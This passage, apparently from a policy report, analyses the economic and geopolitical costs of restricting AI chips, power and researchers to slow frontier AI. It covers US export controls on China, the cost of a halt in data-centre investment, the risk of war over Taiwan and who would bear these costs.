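The calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would end all deaths and all other threats at once, which favors haste. The fifth number, how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, is the weakest. It is invented, because nobody has measured this rate, yet it matters as much as the size of the risk. If the risk barely fell during a pause, waiting would achieve little even if AI were extremely dangerous.

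Carlsmith therefore prefers restraint at each new level of capability to a single long pause, with a way to approve each next step. This is hard to arrange between rival countries. An international body might need a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether the developer's next model was safe, and the United States would expect those secrets to leak to China. Without some way to approve safe models, a restriction could outlast its purpose. For example, Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year.

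### Does it matter how near superintelligence is?

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that the right policy on chips depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or levelling off. If superintelligence is near, delaying China by a few years could let the United States reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. If it is far off, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and encourage China to make its own chips.

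Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) accepted this reasoning and concluded that controls should be looser because progress seemed to have hit a wall. Epoch AI's index and METR's study of Anthropic have since undermined that premise by showing continued rapid progress. Even if superintelligence took longer to arrive, the controls would still have some use, because ordinary AI can also help with hacking or weapons.

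Brookings is asking how to keep an advantage over China. If the aim is instead to delay dangerous AI everywhere, waiting until the danger is close has a serious drawback. The AI Futures Model's simulations suggest that a freeze on compute delays AI much less if it starts late. However, Grace reports the view that safety work is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study models much like them. Governments could address both concerns by limiting the growth of the chip stock early and saving stricter limits on training for later. That would make sense if AI is within a few years of automating its own research, but would be a costly precaution if that were decades away.

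### Who would control the chips?

Some critics fear that strict compute controls would be as dangerous as the AI they are meant to stop. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and these critics say nobody knows how to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. Controls on uranium, which defenders often cite as a comparison, don't require a government to watch everyone who uses electricity. The critics also warn that whoever ran the compute controls would have power over something much of the economy needs, and that a government becoming less democratic could use that power to stay in office.

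Carlsmith shares part of this worry. A national regulator can approve AI without building it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. No similar neutral authority exists between countries, so controls might lead to a single international AI project, or to one country enforcing the rules on everyone else by military force. But unrestricted development could also give a few companies or one government enormous power. Giving the controls expiry dates and having several independent bodies oversee them would reduce the risk of abuse, but might also make the controls easier to break.

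The objection applies much less to limits on supply. If ASML or TSMC halted deliveries, no one would need to monitor how people use their chips. But the halt would make existing chips more valuable, and a few American companies own most of them. Limits on use are more intrusive, and become more so as algorithms improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to fewer than two after two years to stop a small group from training better models than before. Inspectors would then be monitoring small laboratories and ordinary businesses, unless the treaty's ban on research had slowed the improvement in methods.

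## What would restrictions cost, and who would pay?

By 2022, US restrictions on selling to Chinese companies had cut the share value of American suppliers by about $130 billion. Stopping the growth of AI worldwide would cost far more, possibly $1 trillion in a single year, though any such estimate is much less reliable. That cost depends mainly on how quickly the affected companies and workers could find other customers or jobs.

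### What American suppliers have lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese customers to similar American companies that exported to other Chinese customers. When the Commerce Department restricted sales to a customer, its suppliers' shares fell on average by 2.5% more than general market movements would explain. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. The 95% interval for the first few days runs from 1.5% to 3.8%, so the total could be from about $80 billion to $200 billion.

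Afterwards, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, compared with similar companies. Adding these losses to the $130 billion would double-count, because a share price already reflects the profits investors expect.

Besides losing the banned sales, the suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were not restricted, probably for fear that those customers would resell the goods to restricted ones. Over the next three years they did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up the loss. The share price data end in 2022, so they mostly show the effect of earlier controls, such as those on Huawei, rather than the AI chip controls that began that October.

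CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no damage from the AI chip controls. It compared research spending at 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after the controls. Spending rose 68% at the companies the controls affected and 27% at the others. The most likely explanation is that the affected companies sold AI chips, or the machines to make them, just as demand for AI surged. They might have spent even more on research without the controls. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital investment, so suppliers seem to have responded to lost sales mainly by cutting jobs.

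### When another customer takes the chips

Nvidia's H20 was hard to resell because the company had designed it for China. When Washington began requiring licences for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). It also couldn't ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The two figures probably overlap, since some of the unshipped chips would have come from the same stock.

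By late 2026, Nvidia had so many other customers that losing China barely affected its results. Its last quarter of licensed sales there brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter without selling any data-centre processors to China.

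The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's Colette Kress said the rule would not reduce total revenue, because so many other buyers were waiting. The estimates may differ because Jefferies did not subtract what Nvidia would recover by selling the same chips to other buyers.

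In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to the company and was growing 50% a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). At that rate it would be worth $75 billion in 2026. Restrictions would cost Nvidia that much in sales only if it could have supplied China without taking chips from other customers. As long as Nvidia sells every chip it can make, its loss is small, but that loss would grow if demand for AI weakened.

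ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a think tank that opposes broad controls, estimates losses for the whole US chip industry. American companies sold $77 billion of chips of all kinds to China in 2024, so losing a tenth of those sales would cost them about $8 billion a year. Because the industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on research, ITIF assumes that research spending would fall by 17.7% of the lost sales, or $14 billion if all the sales were lost. CSIS's findings suggest that this is too pessimistic during a boom. ITIF also assumes that foreign companies would make all the sales the Americans lost, including $21 billion for South Korean companies and $9 billion for Chinese ones, so the United States would lose a lot but worldwide sales would not fall.

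Equipment makers have fewer alternatives to Chinese customers. According to Dylan, China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines in 2024. If China stopped buying them, ASML's other customers would have to buy more than three times as many to make up the loss. Some of the loss would reach smaller European companies, because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

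Some of these losses may outlast the controls. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Beijing no longer trusts American chip suppliers and will keep them out even if Washington eases the controls. In June, Brookings put the American share of China's AI chip market at zero. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales soon disproved that estimate, but the halt in November fits the paper's argument. But the controls aren't the only reason. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that replacing foreign chipmaking equipment was official Chinese policy before the United States began its recent controls in 2018.

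### What the controls cost China

The restrictions also hurt the companies they target, as intended. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that Chinese and other foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, its main list of restricted buyers, lost revenue, staff and assets. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

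Chinese taxpayers are paying for replacements. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, its third in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. China might have spent much of that money anyway, given its earlier plans.

Beijing's own import limits have added to the cost. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion to $24 billion. Nvidia's reported sales are far too small to include that many chips, so either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

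### What a halt in AI investment would cost

Export controls change who buys AI chips, whereas a worldwide halt would stop anyone from buying them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Analysts expect the major data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 (Mint, *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, 2026).

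The cost of a halt would differ from the total planned spending. Some of that spending is for warehouses and ordinary computing. Some of the workers, factories and money would be put to other uses, and companies would keep whatever they didn't spend. But builders and chipmakers that lost income would spend less, which would hurt other businesses. The table shows how these assumptions affect the estimated cost of a one-year halt in new AI data centres. All the numbers except the planned spending are invented.

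| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending for the year | $730 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Share of it that stops | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the idle resources that find other uses within the year | 75% | 25% |
| Further loss as people and businesses spend less | none | half as much again |
| Output lost | about $90 billion | about $1,000 billion |
| Share of world output | 0.1% | 0.9% |

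In the low case, $365 billion of spending stops and three quarters of the resources go to other uses, leaving a loss of about $90 billion. In the high case, $900 billion of spending stops and only a quarter of the resources go to other uses, leaving a loss of $675 billion that then grows by half to about $1 trillion. World output is about $110 trillion, based on Bloomberg Economics' estimate that $10.6 trillion is 9.6% of it.

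The high estimate is 11 times the low one, although none of the assumptions is extreme. The most important assumption is how quickly resources move to other uses, which alone changes the estimate threefold. That speed depends on the state of the economy and on what each supplier makes. Memory factories could go back to making memory for phones and computers, which is scarce, but a plant that packages AI processors would have fewer alternatives.

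The cost of a limit would also depend on how much warning companies got. Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in its next financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The total equals about six quarters of its current profits. If its customers suddenly stopped buying, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't use or break its contracts, as with the H20 but on a scale almost a hundred times larger. If the limit were announced two years ahead, most of those contracts would run out before it took effect.

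### What it would do to investors

Seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 index of large American companies in spring 2026, according to the Chinese-language article *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* (劉, 2026). If their shares fell by 30% and no others moved, the index would lose about 10%. That would hurt pension savers who have never bought a technology share. Export controls have already had a milder effect of this kind. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers were more volatile and performed worse.

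Lenders are also at risk. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The four largest could probably repay their debts from their other businesses. Smaller data-centre companies that depend on AI customers would be at greater risk.

A fall in share prices should not be added to the lost output in the table, since it partly reflects the same lost profits. Some investors doubt that the spending will pay off, and Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its planned spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion. If those investors are right, a halt would save shareholders from some bad investments. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor quoted by Mint, thinks the worry is overblown, because the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that people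 will pay for AI.

### Benefits that would come later

A delay would also postpone any benefits from AI. The Cairo Review complains that supporters of controls almost never count these benefits, such as better healthcare and progress in climate science.

If AI would bring a lasting benefit, getting it a year late means losing a year of that benefit. If AI eventually raised world output by 1%, each year of delay would cost about $1.1 trillion, more than the high estimate for the investment halt. If it raised output by 10%, the cost would be $11 trillion. If AI led to treatments that prevented one in a hundred of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths.

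These calculations can make almost any delay look ruinous or cheap, depending on how much good one expects AI to do. They also rest on the assumption that the benefit depends on having the newest models. Brookings argues that for most business purposes, being a few months behind the frontier might matter little. Brookings is explaining China's patience, but the point also implies that a short delay at the frontier would cost ordinary businesses little, because they could keep learning to use the models they already had. Research that needs the strongest models would lose more.

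The cost depends on the kind of restriction, because a deep cut in chips would immediately reduce today's AI services, while a cap on the largest training runs would not affect them. None of these cost estimates includes the value of a safer outcome, which is the reason for wanting a delay.

### Retaliation and strained alliances

Chinese retaliation can harm companies that have little to do with frontier AI. In 2025 The Cairo Review predicted that the cost of China's mineral controls would rise within months, as electric-car makers and other companies had to stop production. It also expected long-run costs, because Western countries would have to build whole supply chains of their own for these minerals. However, those supply chains would make the next embargo less damaging.

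In 2023 China also banned the American memory maker Micron from its critical infrastructure. Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips in China, ITIF reports. Like Nvidia, Micron can find other buyers, and the current memory shortage makes that easier.

Controls can also damage relations with friendly governments. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have capped the number of advanced chips that 120 countries could receive, including Israel, India and Singapore (ITIF, 2025). No one can put a reliable price on lost goodwill, but the American officials Dylan interviewed valued goodwill enough to delay using their strongest legal tool against the Dutch.

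Allies also have a financial reason to resist joining controls. Crosignani and colleagues found that when the United States acted alone, revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied the restricted Chinese customers, particularly companies in allied countries. Joint controls are more effective because they stop allied companies from supplying those customers, but the income those companies would lose makes the controls harder to negotiate.

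### The risk of war over Taiwan

The largest possible cost of restrictions, and the most disputed, is a higher chance of war over Taiwan. Bloomberg estimates that such a war would cost $10.6 trillion, so each percentage point added to the chance of war in a given year has an expected cost of about $106 billion, not counting deaths. A control that raised the chance by two percentage points would have a higher expected cost than American suppliers' measured loss in share value.

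The Cairo Review argues that chip controls raise the risk of war over Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to human-level AI using chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not, and might also consider attacking American data centres. Cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips could add to the danger, because China would then have less to lose if a war destroyed the factories.

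But this argument rests on Beijing's fear of losing the race, so it applies mainly to controls that slow only China. If limits also held back American developers, Beijing would have less reason to fear that the United States was about to win. China would also still need Taiwan's factories for many other chips. So even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and it may differ between one-sided and joint restrictions.

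### Who pays first

When chips are scarce, the buyers with the smallest budgets lose access first. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026. A university with a fixed budget could then rent 23% less computing power, while a frontier developer with fast-growing revenue could pay more. Startups and researchers in poorer countries are in the same position as the university, and would bear much of the cost of a chip limit long before it slowed the companies it targeted.

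Sellers gain from a shortage. SK Hynix reported 198% revenue growth as memory ran short, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Higher prices mostly move money from buyers to sellers, so the loss to society is much smaller than the loss to buyers. A government could use an auction or a tax to collect some of this money and help universities pay for chips.

Who pays also depends on which part of the supply chain governments restrict. If they stopped deliveries of EUV machines, advanced chips of every kind would become scarcer, and buyers of phones and cars would eventually pay more. If they banned only AI chips, factories could make more chips of other kinds, and phones and computers might become cheaper.

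When data centres and homes compete for the same limited electricity supply, households pay more, and a limit on data centres would help them. A gas plant costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, so keeping 10 gigawatts of data centres off the grid could save about $30 billion in new power plants, plus the cost of power lines. Households would get that saving only if they would otherwise have helped pay for those plants through their bills. They could instead lose money if a utility had already built capacity for data centres that never opened and spread the cost over its remaining customers. Long contracts like Virginia's are meant to prevent this.

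Restrictions on researchers mainly harm a few people, whom governments choose mostly by nationality. Someone refused a visa may lose a job, a degree or years of work with colleagues. Their employer loses much less if it can hire them in another country. Visa fees such as the $100,000 charge burden startups and universities most.

### Chips, power and researchers compared

The benefits lost by waiting a month for better AI are roughly the same whatever causes the delay, so restrictions on chips, energy and talent differ mainly in what it costs to cause it. A rough measure of that cost is the income lost by people and companies that would have supplied the restricted input, divided by the months of delay.

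A two-year chip halt would cost $180 billion to $2 trillion, assuming it costs twice as much as the one-year halt in the earlier table. If algorithms had supplied half of all progress and kept improving, the halt would delay the frontier by 12 months, or by only six if developers spent the first year outbidding other users for existing chips.

If governments barred half of 10,000 frontier researchers from their jobs for 15 months, each barred researcher might lose $200,000 to $1 million a year by working elsewhere. Based on estimates of how much research depends on staff, the ban would delay frontier AI by 0.7 to 2.1 months. The number of researchers and their losses are guesses.

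| Measure | Delay | Income lost | Cost per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year halt in new AI chips | 6 to 12 months | $180 billion to $2 trillion | $15 billion to $340 billion |
| Half of researchers barred for 15 months | 0.7 to 2.1 months | $1.3 billion to $6.3 billion | $0.6 billion to $9 billion |

Restricting researchers looks cheaper per month of delay than restricting chips, even when the highest estimate for researchers is compared with the lowest for chips. But it can't cause much delay, since losing 70% of the staff would add less than four months. The comparison also omits the cost of chips doing less useful work without enough people to direct them. And if the researchers joined a competitor, the restrictions might impose a cost on them without delaying the frontier at all.

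A two-year freeze on the power available to AI would delay the frontier by about nine months, compared with 12 for the chip halt, because developers could keep replacing old chips with more efficient ones. To match the chip halt's cost per month of delay, the freeze would have to cost about a quarter less in total. It might, since chipmakers would still be selling those replacements. But a freeze that took effect after developers had bought their equipment would be more wasteful. At $38 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, each gigawatt of finished but unpowered data centre would cost its owner about $630 million a month.

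Controls on China alone cost the United States much less than any of these measures, as long as Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers. But they barely delay frontier AI worldwide, so each month of delay could still be very expensive.
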